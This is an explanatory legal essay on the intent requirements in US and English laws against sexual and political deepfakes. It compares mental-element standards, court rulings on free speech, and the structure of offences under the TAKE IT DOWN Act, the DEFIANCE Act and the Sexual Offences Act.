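# Intent requirements in the law on AI misuse: intimate deepfakes, election deepfakes and fraud

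## What an intent requirement is, and what cheap generation changes

An intent requirement is a rule that makes a person liable for an act only if they had a certain state of mind when they did it. Lawyers call that state of mind the mental element, or mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". Most serious crimes in the United States and the United Kingdom have one, as do some civil wrongs, such as fraud. Legislators have recently had to choose mental elements for laws on deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos of real people doing or saying things they never did. According to Ballotpedia, 45 US states had laws on pornographic deepfakes by July 2025 (*State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report*, 2025), and 28 had laws on political deepfakes by January 2026 (*Deepfake policy in the United States*, 2026).

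The English case *Sweet v Parsley* (1970) shows why a defendant's state of mind matters. A landlady had let a farmhouse to students and seldom went there. The students smoked cannabis, and a court convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for that purpose, although she knew nothing about it. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, quashed the conviction. Parliament had not mentioned knowledge in the offence, but the judges held that a conviction still required it.

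A conviction is a public judgement that someone did wrong, and that judgement is hard to defend when the person did not know what they were doing. The threat of punishment also can't deter people from something they don't know they are doing. But an intent requirement means prosecutors have to prove what the defendant was thinking, and some people who deserve conviction escape because prosecutors can't prove it.

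### The five standards

Most American lawyers describe the mental elements of crimes in terms taken from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 for state legislatures to copy. England (2022) observes in *Stated Culpability Requirements* that the Code's rules on mental elements, centred on section 2.02, have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code. Pennsylvania's legislature adopted these rules nearly word for word in its *General requirements of culpability*, but wrote "intentionally" where the Code has "purposely".

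Section 2.02 has four standards, and section 2.05 deals with liability that needs none of them. A man who posts a fake nude of a woman he knows could meet any of the five:

- He acts purposely as to a result if it is his "conscious object" to cause it. He posts the picture so that her employer will dismiss her.
- He acts knowingly if he is aware that a fact is so or, for a result, "practically certain that his conduct will cause such a result". He posts it to earn advertising money, sure that it will humiliate her but not caring either way.
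- He acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. He thinks she may well not have agreed, and posts anyway.
- He acts negligently if he "should be aware" of such a risk and isn't, and a reasonable person would have been far more careful. It never crosses his mind to ask whether she agreed.
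- Under strict liability his state of mind is irrelevant. He is liable even if an impostor had sent him a convincing consent form in her name. The Code's drafters called this absolute liability and kept it for minor violations and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly wanted it.

Purpose and knowledge are the easiest mental states to confuse. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* illustrates the difference with a campaigner against child labour who blows up a factory, practically certain that the night guard will die but hoping he will survive. The campaigner kills the guard knowingly but not purposely. Recklessness differs from negligence in that a reckless person is aware of the risk.

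England has no general code of this kind. Its definitions come mostly from court decisions, which the *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2024) sets out for trial judges. Intention is the closest English term to purpose, and means acting in order to bring about a result, however poor the chances of success. It can be broader than purpose, because a jury may also find intention where the result was virtually certain and the defendant knew that. The factory bomber could therefore be an intentional killer in England. Knowledge usually concerns facts and means true belief. Recklessness means taking a risk that the person is aware of, when doing so is unreasonable in the circumstances they know about. The risk does not have to be "substantial", so the English term covers slightly more people than the American one.

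Both systems also address wilful blindness, where a person takes care not to find out the facts. Under the Code, awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists counts as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it doesn't. English judges let a jury infer knowledge when a defendant "deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious". The English judge Mr Justice Devlin saw "a vast distinction" between wilful blindness and negligently failing to make the inquiries that a prudent person would make.

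Intention is also different from motive. A prosecutor who must prove that someone intended a result need not prove why they wanted it or that they planned it in advance. A student who makes a fake nude to amuse his friends still intends to make it. His wish to amuse them matters only if the offence requires some aim beyond making the image.

### One fake nude, part by part

A crime consists of several parts, which lawyers call elements, and a legislature can require a different mental state for each. Section 2.02 of the Code requires one of the four standards for "each material element" of an offence. If a statute sets no standard, recklessness is enough. If it sets only one, that standard applies to every element unless the legislature plainly meant otherwise.

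Suppose a man uses a nudification tool to turn a holiday photo of a clothed colleague into a realistic naked image of her. A prosecutor or claimant may then have to address his state of mind on up to five points: the making or posting of the image, the fact that it is fake, her lack of consent, the harm to her, and any further purpose he had, such as harassing her.

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a US federal crime to publish an intimate deepfake, termed a "digital forgery" in the Act. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill that the US Senate passed in January 2026, would let the person shown sue for damages over sharing. One clause would also cover making a fake with no plan to share it. In England, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created an offence of making a fake intimate image of an adult, in force since 6 February 2026.

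| Part | Publishing a fake of an adult (US crime) | Making a fake (US civil bill) | Making a fake of an adult (English crime) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Knowledge | Knowledge | Intention |
| The image is fake | Knowledge, if "knowingly" covers more than the publishing | Knowledge, on the same reading | No separate requirement |
| She did not consent | None stated | Knowledge or recklessness | No reasonable belief that she consented |
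| Harm | Either intended, or caused with no mental element | Knowledge or recklessness that she was harmed or was likely to be | Not part of the offence |
| Further purpose | None | None | None |

The laws differ most in the row on consent. Under the English offence, a man who honestly but carelessly assumed that his colleague wouldn't mind is guilty, because his belief has to be reasonable, and the court considers any steps he took to find out. Under the American bill, he would be liable only if he at least saw the risk that she objected. The American crime has no stated mental element on this point. In its summary of the elements, the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* lists only the fact that the image was published without her consent. A court applying the Code's rule would extend "knowingly" to that fact too, but Congress never adopted the Code. Judges may in any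 case read a mental element into a law on speech, because the Constitution requires a minimum.

Under the row on harm, guilt can depend on luck. Two men might post similar fakes as a joke, with no wish to hurt anyone. One of the women pictured finds hers and is harmed, but the other never learns of hers. Only the man who posted the first woman's picture has committed the federal crime.

For images of minors, Congress requires that the publisher intend to "abuse, humiliate, harass, or degrade the minor", or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Actual harm is not enough. A man who posted an image of a sixteen-year-old girl as a joke could therefore argue that he lacked the required intent, an argument that would fail if she were twenty and the post had harmed her. The gap is narrower than it looks, since images that amount to child pornography fall under older statutes instead.

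Legislators can also use a further purpose to grade offences by seriousness. The UK's *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, as amended, makes it an offence to share an image that shows "or appears to show" a person in an intimate state, without their consent and without a reasonable belief that they consent. Because the Act includes the words "or appears to show", it is irrelevant whether the sharer knew the image was fake. The more serious versions of the offence also require an intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or a purpose of sexual gratification, as the Solicitors Journal describes in *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media*.

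### Criminal and civil liability

In a criminal case the state must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt; English judges tell jurors that they must be sure. In an ordinary civil case the injured person sues and need only show that her account is more likely than not. "Knowingly" is therefore easier to prove in a civil court, where the defendant risks losing money rather than going to prison. The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for a fake of an adult and three for a fake of a minor. The English offence of making a fake currently carries up to six months. The DEFIANCE Act would let a successful claimant recover a fixed $150,000 without proving what she had lost, or $250,000 if the conduct was linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The bill is not law; CBS News reported on 17 November, in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote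 on* (2026), that it had stalled in the House of Representatives.

Criminal law usually requires a guiltier state of mind than civil law does, because punishment is the heavier consequence, and carelessness is mostly a matter for civil courts. The two American texts reverse that pattern on consent. A person suing for money has to prove that the defendant knew there was no consent or was reckless about it, while the criminal statute specifies no mental state on that point. A civil claim also has practical weaknesses. The victim has to find the person responsible and pay for the case, and Mohlin (2025) points out that a defendant may have no money for damages, whereas a criminal case has police and prosecutors behind it.

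### Two strains

Jurors can't observe a state of mind, so they infer it. English judges tell them to look at what the defendant did and said before, during and after the event. In the case of a single punch, for example, the Judiciary of England and Wales says the jury should consider how much force was used. The work that went into a fake used to be the same sort of evidence. Ballotpedia quotes an account by the US Government Accountability Office in which making a deepfake typically meant training a neural network on "hundreds or thousands of images". Someone who had collected hundreds of pictures of one woman and spent days on the training could hardly claim to have acted on a whim. By 2026, the Senate had found in the DEFIANCE Act that hundreds of apps can produce a fake quickly and without technical expertise. A few seconds of typing is consistent with a settled plan to humiliate someone,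 but also with curiosity, drunkenness, a dare, or a request that produced something more explicit than the user had in mind.

This strain is greatest on laws that require a further purpose and least on laws that require only an intentional act. The law has never required planning, so a person who types a request for a naked picture of a colleague and gets one has intentionally made it, however little time it took. But because making the picture now takes so little effort, the fact that he made it is weaker evidence that he meant to harm her, planned to publish it, or had thought about her consent at all. Effort was already imperfect evidence of these things, since a hobbyist could spend a week on a face swap out of technical pride. The tool may also keep a record of what the user typed, which could be better evidence of his intent than the hours of work used to be.

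The other strain is that anonymity and resharing separate a fake from its maker. An anonymous account posts it, strangers copy it to other sites, and the person shown may never learn where it came from. The Senate made a finding to that effect too. Gordon-Tapiero and Parchomovsky (2026) call identifying the users who create deepfakes "extremely challenging at best", and usually pointless for a claimant because most of them could not pay. They would make the companies that build the generating tools answerable instead. Resharing also makes mental elements harder to apply, because each person who passes the image on has their own state of mind, which tends to be more innocent the further they are from the source. The maker knows that the image is fake and whether the woman agreed, but the tenth person to forward it may know neither. The people investigators can most easily find, who share things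 under their own names, may therefore be the least culpable.

### Five test cases

Any mental element that a legislature picks has to give a tolerable answer for at least these five people.

- A harasser posts sexual fakes of women he knows in order to frighten and shame them. Mohlin cites a real example, a Long Island man jailed in 2023 over deepfakes of eleven women from his high school. He meets every standard, so the only hard question is attribution, meaning proof that he was the one who did it.
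- A teenager makes one fake nude of a classmate "as a joke" and shows it to two friends. He intended to make it, and that he didn't know it was illegal is no defence. Whether he meant to degrade her is open to argument.
- Someone forwards a fake believing it to be real. With a fake clip of a politician, that belief is a complete answer wherever the law requires knowledge of falsity. With a nude it helps much less, because sharing a real one without consent is usually an offence too, and under section 2.04 of the *Model Penal Code* a mistake does not excuse a person who would have been guilty of another offence had the facts been as they supposed.
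- A parodist makes a fake video of a candidate and labels it as fake. In 2025 most states with laws on political deepfakes made an exception for material that carried a disclosure, Ballotpedia found, though three had laws without one. For sexual images the Senate took the opposite view, and under the DEFIANCE Act a label would make no difference.
- A company operates a general-purpose image tool, which some of its users turn to making nudes of real people. In January 2026 the uproar over a flood of such images on Elon Musk's platform X, which Bloomberg Government described in *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026), made this case a familiar one. The operator may be practically certain that abuse is happening somewhere among millions of requests and still know nothing of any particular picture or the woman in it.

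## The least mental fault courts accept in laws on speech and images

Convictions would be easier to win if the law punished everyone who posts a fake nude, whatever they knew or believed. But judges in the United States and England presume that a crime requires a guilty mind unless the legislature clearly decided otherwise. In the United States, the First Amendment, the Constitution's free-speech guarantee, also prevents legislators from punishing most kinds of speech without requiring a mental element, however clearly they write the law.

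### The presumption of a guilty mind

In the leading American case, *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector took spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge wouldn't let the jury consider that belief, and the jury convicted him of stealing government property. The Supreme Court reversed because theft had always required a dishonest intention, and the justices would not assume that Congress had abolished that requirement by failing to mention it.

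*Staples v. United States* (1994) applied the presumption to a modern regulatory offence. A man owned a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically, which made it a machine gun he should have registered. The law did not specify what an owner had to know, and the maximum sentence was ten years. The justices held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically.

*Elonis v. United States* (2015) concerned a man who posted violent fantasies about his estranged wife on Facebook. The Supreme Court said that when a criminal statute specifies no mental state, it would read in only what is needed to separate wrongful conduct from innocent conduct. A threat is wrongful because of its threatening content, so the speaker's mental state must extend to that content. It was not enough that a reasonable person would have felt threatened. The Court left open whether recklessness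 would suffice.

The same reasoning bears on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which states no mental element for consent. Publishing an intimate image of an adult is usually lawful if she agreed to it, and her lack of consent is most of what makes publication wrong. A federal judge who followed *Elonis* would therefore have good reason to require that the publisher had some awareness that she had not agreed.

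The English presumption is at least as strong. The House of Lords went further in *B v DPP* (2000) than it had in *Sweet v Parsley*, the case of the landlady whose tenants smoked cannabis. A fifteen-year-old boy had pestered a thirteen-year-old girl on a bus for oral sex, which was an offence if she was under fourteen. He said he had believed she was older. The Lords held that the prosecution had to prove he had no such belief, and that an honest belief did not have to be reasonable.

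But the English rule is only a guide to what Parliament meant, so Parliament can set a different standard. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 changed the law so that a belief about age has to be reasonable, and is irrelevant if the child is under thirteen. In 2008 the House of Lords upheld a fifteen-year-old boy's conviction under that Act, although the twelve-year-old girl had told him she was fifteen. Parliament was likewise free to require that a belief in consent be reasonable when it wrote the offence of making a fake intimate image.

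### Booksellers, distributors and newspapers

American legislators have less freedom when they regulate speech, a limit that goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. California* (1959). Eleazer Smith, a Los Angeles bookseller, received a 30-day jail sentence for selling a pulp novel he had never read, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Smith v. California*. A city ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, and the California courts had interpreted it as imposing strict liability.

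The justices assumed that the novel was obscene, which meant that the First Amendment did not protect it. They struck the ordinance down anyway because a bookseller who can go to jail for any obscene book on his shelves will stock only books he has inspected, and his customers will lose lawful books that he had no time to read. The city compared its ordinance with food laws, which often hold a seller liable however careful he was. The justices accepted that a state may use such laws to make grocers check everything they sell, but the Constitution protects the supply of books in a way it does not protect the supply of food.

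The rule thus mainly protects readers and other booksellers, and Smith only incidentally. The state objected that booksellers would lie about what they had read. The Court answered that a jury can infer knowledge from the circumstances, without an eyewitness who saw the bookseller reading. Justice Black agreed with the result but thought the victory nearly worthless, since legislators could keep their old censorship laws by adding a few words about knowledge. The Court did not decide which mental element would be enough, or whether a state could ever require a bookseller to investigate.

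In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994) the Court considered the distribution of sexual videos of minors, where the case for strict liability looks strongest. The owner of a video business had sold tapes that a pornographic actress had made before she turned eighteen. The most natural grammatical reading of the federal statute required him to know that he was shipping a video, but not that the performer was a minor. The Court read "knowingly" to cover her age as well, partly because the other reading would have raised serious constitutional doubts under *Smith*. It treated producers differently because a producer meets the performer and can check her age, while a distributor sees only the tape. Similarly, the maker of a deepfake is in a better position to know the facts than the tenth person to forward it.

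The best-known rule of this kind comes from a civil case, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama city official sued the newspaper over an advertisement that contained factual errors about the treatment of civil-rights protesters, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court held that a public official could win damages for defamation only by proving that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Lawyers call this standard "actual malice", though it does not require ill will. The Court later extended the standard to public figures generally, but a state may let private people recover their actual losses by proving only negligence.

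### Threats and *Counterman*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) is the fullest recent account of why speech laws need a mental element and how demanding it has to be. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Each time she blocked him, he opened a new account. Some messages were banal, but in others he imagined her death. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. A Colorado jury convicted him of stalking under a test that required only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

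Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys, not on the speaker's mental state. The First Amendment does not protect threats, and an unwitting threat is as frightening as any other. But people who can't be sure where the line falls will say less than the law allows. They may fear that they will misjudge whether their words are a threat, that a court will misjudge them, or that they will have to pay for a lawyer. Requiring a mental element reduces that fear, but it also lets some people who made real threats go free.

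The majority chose recklessness, which requires that the speaker saw the risk that others would take his words as threatening violence and went ahead anyway. It reasoned that such a person is already blameworthy, and that requiring purpose or knowledge would have blocked more prosecutions while protecting little additional speech. The Court has required intent for incitement to lawbreaking because incitement is so close to fiery political protest. Kagan thought the lawful speech closest to threats was less valuable and less at risk.

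Seven of the nine justices agreed that Colorado needed to prove some awareness, but two of the seven did not adopt the general recklessness rule. Justice Sotomayor, joined in part by Justice Gorsuch, thought recklessness was more than enough for stalking but saw no need to decide whether it was enough to punish a single threatening statement. That distinction could matter if a man sends fake nudes to the same woman week after week, because his prosecution could rest on the repeated contact as well as on the pictures.

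Justice Barrett's dissent, which Justice Thomas joined, disputed the argument about self-censorship. A threat has to express an intention to commit unlawful violence against particular people, and a jury has to consider its context. She argued that these requirements already exclude hyperbole and jokes, and that Counterman's lawyers had struggled to name past prosecutions that came close to punishing protected speech. She also thought the majority had applied the rule for defamation of public figures to threats against private citizens, who now have less protection from threats than from lies about their reputations.

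Barrett also objected that the ruling reached well beyond criminal trials. A woman seeking a restraining order might now have to prove that her harasser knew his messages could sound threatening. That could be hard if he is delusional, lies about what he knew, or leaves no evidence of it. Barrett would have let legislatures set the required level of mental fault, higher for crimes and lower for civil claims. The majority did not answer the point about restraining orders, though it noted that its defamation rule has applied in both civil and criminal cases for more than half a century.

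The minimum therefore varies with the kind of speech:

| Speech | Least mental element | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement to lawbreaking | Intent | That disorder will follow at once |
| Threats of violence | Recklessness | That others could take the words as a threat |
| Defamation of a public figure | Recklessness | That the statement is false |
| Defamation of a private person | Negligence, for actual losses | That the statement is false |
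| Obscenity | Some awareness, level undecided | The character of the material |
| Misleading advertising | None, on Barrett's account | Not applicable |

The last row supports the majority's theory more than Barrett allowed. Kagan replied that advertisers are harder to scare into silence than other speakers, and the fear of silencing people is the reason for requiring a mental element. On that view, the minimum mental fault for any new kind of law depends on how much lawful speech a lower standard would deter.

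### Real intimate images in the state courts

The table has no row for intimate images because the Supreme Court has not ruled on them. Four state supreme courts have ruled on laws against sharing genuine intimate pictures without consent. All four upheld the laws, although the laws required quite different mental states.

Vermont's statute had the most demanding intent requirement. It required a purpose to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person shown, or to profit. In *State v. VanBuren* (2019), the defendant had posted nude photos that another woman had sent to a man, and said she would ruin that woman. The Vermont Supreme Court also read "knowingly" as covering the lack of consent as well as the disclosure. It called this intent requirement rigorous and counted it among the features that made the law narrow enough to survive, but expressed no opinion on whether the law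 would have survived without the purpose requirement. The defendant still won. The court treated a reasonable expectation of privacy as part of the offence, and the state could not show that the woman had one in pictures she had sent to that man.

The Illinois law challenged in *People v. Austin* (2019) did not require any purpose beyond sharing the images. Bethany Austin's former partner had been telling relatives that she was to blame for their break-up. She replied with a letter giving her side, and attached his text messages with another woman, including the woman's nude pictures. Austin could plausibly claim that she meant to defend herself, but the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law. It interpreted "should have known" as requiring "a reasonable awareness" that the woman did not consent, and noted that the law also required intentional dissemination. According to the Chicago Daily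 Law Bulletin's *Illinois revenge porn law survives high court challenge* (2019), Justice Garman dissented, arguing that without a malicious purpose or proof of specific harm the law cast "the net of criminality too far".

Minnesota's courts disagreed over how much mental fault the state's law had to require. Michael Casillas used his former girlfriend's password to get into her online accounts, found a video of her having sex with another man, and sent it to 44 people after she had warned him that this was a crime. The statute covered anyone who intentionally disseminated such an image when they knew "or reasonably should know" that the person did not consent. The state's Court of Appeals struck down the statute because it required no intent to harm and let negligence suffice, according to a brief supporting Casillas by the ACLU of Minnesota, a civil-liberties group. The Minnesota Supreme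 Court reinstated the statute in *State v. Casillas* (2020). It applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, under which a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

The court gave significant weight to the word "intentionally", observing that the statute did not cover negligent, accidental or even reckless distribution. That is true of the act of sending, but the statute did cover people who were negligent about consent, the question that had troubled the Court of Appeals. The judges did not separately defend this negligence standard. They noted instead that obtaining consent is not difficult, because the sender can simply ask.

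Indiana's law also used the words "knows or reasonably should know" and did not require a purpose to harm. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld it, also under strict scrutiny, in *State v. Katz* (2022), a case about a man who had filmed his girlfriend during a sexual act and sent the clip to someone else. Arizona's original 2014 statute had the "should have known" standard and required no purpose to harm, but legislators later added an intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce (Yang 2021, *Minnesota Revenge Porn Law*).

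The four rulings suggest that a legislature need not require an intent to harm, and that a negligent mistake about consent can be enough for a conviction if the sharing itself is deliberate. But all four courts ruled before *Counterman*, where the Supreme Court held that negligence is not enough to punish threats. A defendant today would cite that decision against a "should have known" standard. Prosecutors would reply that the state courts had applied the tests for protected speech to those laws, whereas *Counterman* set a condition for punishing threats, which are unprotected.

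### Does the reasoning carry over to fakes?

If the minimum depends on how much lawful speech a law would deter, individuals who post fake nudes have a weaker argument for a demanding minimum than Counterman did. He had to guess how a stranger would take his words. A man who wants to post a fake nude of a colleague needs to know only whether she agreed, and he can ask her. If he is unsure and doesn't post it, the effect on public debate is very small.

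The argument for requiring more than negligence gets stronger the further the defendant is from the maker of the image. Someone who reposts a picture of a stranger may have no way to tell whether she is a consenting performer, or whether she exists. A website with millions of uploads is even more like the bookseller in *Smith*. A negligence standard could also deter sexual mockery of the powerful that is crude but political. The Illinois court in *Austin* applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny partly because the pictures concerned a purely private matter. That reasoning would not help a state prosecuting the maker of an obscene cartoon-like video of a president.

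The Illinois court applied a less strict constitutional test because it treated the state's law as a protection of privacy, but that reasoning only partly fits fakes. The judges compared the law with rules against disclosing medical records or Social Security numbers, which protect true information that someone wanted to keep secret. A fake made from a public holiday photo discloses no such information, and no one obtained the photo in confidence. The Minnesota and Illinois statutes both required that the image come from circumstances in which the person expected privacy, and the Vermont prosecution failed because that expectation was missing. A legislature that copies these laws for deepfakes has to drop this condition, which was one of the limits that persuaded the courts to uphold them.

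The argument from harm applies to fakes much better. The Minnesota judges described victims who lost jobs, suffered lasting psychological damage or killed themselves after their pictures spread. An employer who believes a fake is real may well react in the same way. The old civil wrongs that deal with falsehood also offer a model, because a fake is a false picture. Yang sets out the rule for one of them, false light, which covers publicity that misrepresents someone in a highly offensive way and requires that the defendant knew of the falsity or recklessly disregarded it. A deepfake's maker always meets that standard, but someone who forwards the fake believing it genuine does not, so his liability has to depend on consent instead.

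Recklessness about consent is therefore the safest standard for an American legislature, and the DEFIANCE Act uses it. Negligence is defensible for people who post pictures of someone they know, but open to challenge for strangers who repost them. Strict liability about consent would be hard to defend for anyone who did not make the image. Using civil claims instead of prosecution would probably not lower the minimum fault required. The Minnesota judges quoted *Sullivan* for the principle that a state may not do by civil law what it may not do by criminal law.

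For victims, a recklessness rule would be less of an obstacle than Barrett's examples imply. Once a woman has told a man that she objects to a fake, he can hardly deny knowing it if he posts again. The harder cases are first posts and companies that never hear from the victim. Minnesota's strict-liability law on nudification tools will test the question for companies. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects that a federal appeal court's review of the law may settle what state of mind AI companies must have to be liable.

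### The European contrast

European human-rights law has no equivalent of the American minimum. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression in Article 10 and private life in Article 8, and the European Court of Human Rights balances the two case by case. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a drug-smuggling case, the court held that states may under certain conditions punish an objective fact without proof of intent or negligence, but must keep legal presumptions against a defendant within reasonable limits.

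Strict liability does not automatically invalidate a speech law. In *Delfi v Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an award of €320 against a news site for readers' abusive comments, although the site had removed them on the day it received a complaint. The court considered how extreme the comments were, the site's commercial interest and the small sum. An American court following *Smith* would have started by asking what the site knew.

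The Convention can also work against a mental element that is too demanding. In *Söderman v Sweden* (2013), a man hid a camera in a bathroom to film his fourteen-year-old stepdaughter. A Swedish appeal court acquitted him of sexual molestation because he had not intended her to find out, and Sweden had no general offence of covert filming. The Strasbourg court held that Sweden had breached her right to respect for private life, since neither its criminal law nor its civil law had given her a remedy. If a European state made deepfake offences depend on an intention to distress the victim and offered victims no other remedy, it could face the same complaint from a woman whose harasser had hoped she would never see the pictures.

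## Sharing fake intimate images: intent to harm or lack of consent

American courts have let legislatures set very different mental-state requirements in laws on intimate images. Some laws punish a person for sharing an image only if he meant to harm the person shown, while others punish anyone who shares it without her consent, whatever his motive. The TAKE IT DOWN Act mixes the two approaches. The choice matters most in cases like that of a man who posts a fake nude of a colleague in a group chat because he finds it funny. He knows she hasn't agreed to it, but he doesn't want to hurt her and hopes she never finds out.

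### Laws that require a purpose to harm

In 2019 Virginia became one of the first states to cover deepfakes when it added the words "falsely created videographic or still image" to its statute on real nude pictures. The statute already applied only to someone who "with the intent to coerce, harass, or intimidate, maliciously disseminates or sells" an image, so the same requirement applied to fakes. The consent requirement is much easier to meet. It is met if the person "knows or has reason to know" that he has no authority to share the picture. The man in the group chat plainly meets that standard, but prosecutors would struggle to show that he intended to coerce, harass or intimidate anyone.

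*The Psychology of Nonconsensual Porn* (Eaton and McGlynn, 2020) cites a study in which just over half of the state laws on nonconsensual porn required a motive to cause harm. Legislators described that motive with verbs including humiliate, degrade, offend, harass, intimidate and terrify. The choice of verb can decide a case, because a man who posts a picture to show his friends how little he thinks of a woman may mean to degrade her without meaning to intimidate her.

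England once had such a law too. From 2015, section 33 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act punished people who disclosed a private sexual picture without the consent of the person in it, but only if they acted "with the intention of causing that individual distress". It did not apply to pictures that someone had altered to make them sexual, so it did not cover deepfakes. According to 5KBW, a London barristers' chambers, the need to prove that intention was widely thought to be an important reason for the low number of prosecutions.

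The intent-to-harm requirement limits conviction to people whose conduct hardly anyone would excuse, and it helps a law survive a First Amendment challenge, as it did in Vermont. But a defendant can easily deny that he wanted to cause harm, and prosecutors can't easily disprove the denial. He can admit that he shared the picture, knew it was fake and knew the woman in it would be appalled, and still win an acquittal by persuading the jury that he only wanted a laugh.

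### England's move to consent

The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) argued for dropping the intent requirement. The Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, gave two reasons. First, people share intimate images as a joke, for money, for status, in exchange for other images, or for no clear reason, and the person shown suffers whatever the motive. Second, prosecutions failed or never started when a suspect admitted sharing an image without consent but nobody could prove that he meant to cause distress. The Commission received 354 written responses to its consultation, and more than 300 consultees supported an offence that applied regardless of motive. Victims' groups and lawyers were prominent among them, so the figure does not show what the general public thinks.

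The Commission still gave purpose a role. It proposed a "base" offence defined by lack of consent, with more serious offences for people who act for sexual gratification or to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim. It accepted that the harm to the victim does not depend on the motive, but justified heavier sentences for these offenders because they are more to blame. It compared this with murder and manslaughter, where the result is the same but the killer's state of mind determines the crime.

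The UK Parliament adopted most of this structure in section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, in force since 31 January 2024. A person (A) commits the base offence by intentionally sharing an image that shows or appears to show another person (B) in an intimate state, when "B does not consent" and "A does not reasonably believe that B consents". The man in the group chat is guilty. So is someone who forwards the picture without thinking about whether the woman consents, because he has no belief about it. Someone who attaches the wrong file by accident does not commit the offence, since he did not share the picture intentionally. The Act defines sharing broadly, so a person who "gives or shows" the picture to one other person has shared it, even if he only passes a phone across a table.

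The base offence carries up to six months in prison, and the versions that require a purpose carry up to two years. If a jury isn't sure that the defendant meant to cause "alarm, distress or humiliation", or that he acted for sexual gratification, it can convict him of the base offence instead. Under section 33, a jury with the same doubt had to acquit.

Parliament left the words about reasonable belief out of the distress version of the offence, though it kept them in the other two. Read literally, the distress version makes a man guilty if he shares an image to humiliate a woman, even if he had good reason to think she had agreed to the sharing. The courts presume that a crime requires a guilty mind, but that presumption is harder to apply here because Parliament included the reasonable belief test in the neighbouring subsections. The point will seldom matter, because someone who sets out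 to humiliate a woman rarely has good grounds for thinking she agreed.

A person charged with the base offence has a defence if he proves that he had a reasonable excuse. The Commission had in mind police investigations, court cases, medical and educational uses, and the rare news story of national importance that only an intimate image could prove. A fake can't prove that a sexual encounter took place, so in deepfake cases the defence will mostly protect people who pass the image to the police, or to the woman to warn her.

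Academics who replied to the Commission's earlier proposals mostly wanted the law to go further. McGlynn and Rackley (2021), in *Policy Briefing on Law Commission Consultation on Intimate Image Abuse*, agreed that prosecutors should not have to prove specific harm to the victim. An article on abusive relationships, *The impact of proposed intimate image abuse offences on domestic violence*, argued for adding an intention to control or coerce, but Parliament did not add one. An abuser who shares a fake so that his partner will lose her friends and depend on him commits the base offence, but he faces two years only if the jury finds, as many would, that he also meant to alarm, distress or humiliate her, or acted for sexual gratification.

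Threats to share an intimate image are easier to prosecute. The person making the threat need only have intended the victim, or someone who knows her, to fear that he would carry it out, or have been reckless about causing that fear. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the image exists, which helps now that someone can make the threat before making the fake.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has since applied the same three-part structure to taking intimate pictures. It also tightens the sharing offence, so that if a man deceives a woman about the nature or purpose of the sharing, the law will treat her as not having consented and him as not having believed that she did. These provisions did not take effect when the Act became law.

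### The TAKE IT DOWN Act on images of adults

The U.S. Congress made it a crime to "knowingly publish a digital forgery" of an adult online if four further conditions are met:

- She did not consent to the publication.
- She had not voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting.
- What the image depicts "is not a matter of public concern".
- The publication "is intended to cause harm" or "causes harm, including psychological, financial, or reputational harm", to her.

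Prosecutors must prove all four beyond reasonable doubt. If an American defendant says that his fake is political comment, the prosecution has to prove that it isn't, whereas an English defendant has to prove his excuse. The Act covers only fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture, so crude composites and cartoons fall outside it. Prosecutors have already won a first conviction under the Act.

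The word "publish" may allow many people to escape liability. Congress did not define it, and the Congressional Research Service thinks a court could decide that someone who emails a picture to one other person has not published it. At least one federal court has taken a broader view of publishing under a different section of the same statute, but judges may resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Sharing a picture in a group chat of six friends falls between emailing it to one person and posting it publicly.

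The law professor Jess Miers points out in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) that "what is depicted", in the condition on public exposure, could mean the body parts or acts in an image rather than the image itself. On that reading, an adult performer who has ever posed nude commercially would have no protection. A performer shown in a fake has a good answer to this, because the scene never happened and so she can't have exposed it to anyone.

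Both sides of the wider dispute object to requiring actual harm. Miers complains that a person who acted in good faith can become a criminal because of what happens after he posts. Eaton and McGlynn, writing about North Dakota's law, argued that such a requirement intrudes further on the victim's privacy, because she has to show what the episode did to her, and implies that there is one proper way for a victim to react. Both objections are sound, because actual harm is a poor measure of the publisher's fault and because someone who shares a sexual fake has wronged the woman in it even if she bears it well.

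The condition is also hard to apply to images that spread, because prosecutors must link the harm to the specific publication charged. That link is easy to show for the first post that reaches a woman's employer and much harder for the fortieth copy on a site she has never visited. For the later copy, prosecutors would probably have to prove that the person who posted it intended harm, which is the burden Congress seemed to be avoiding.

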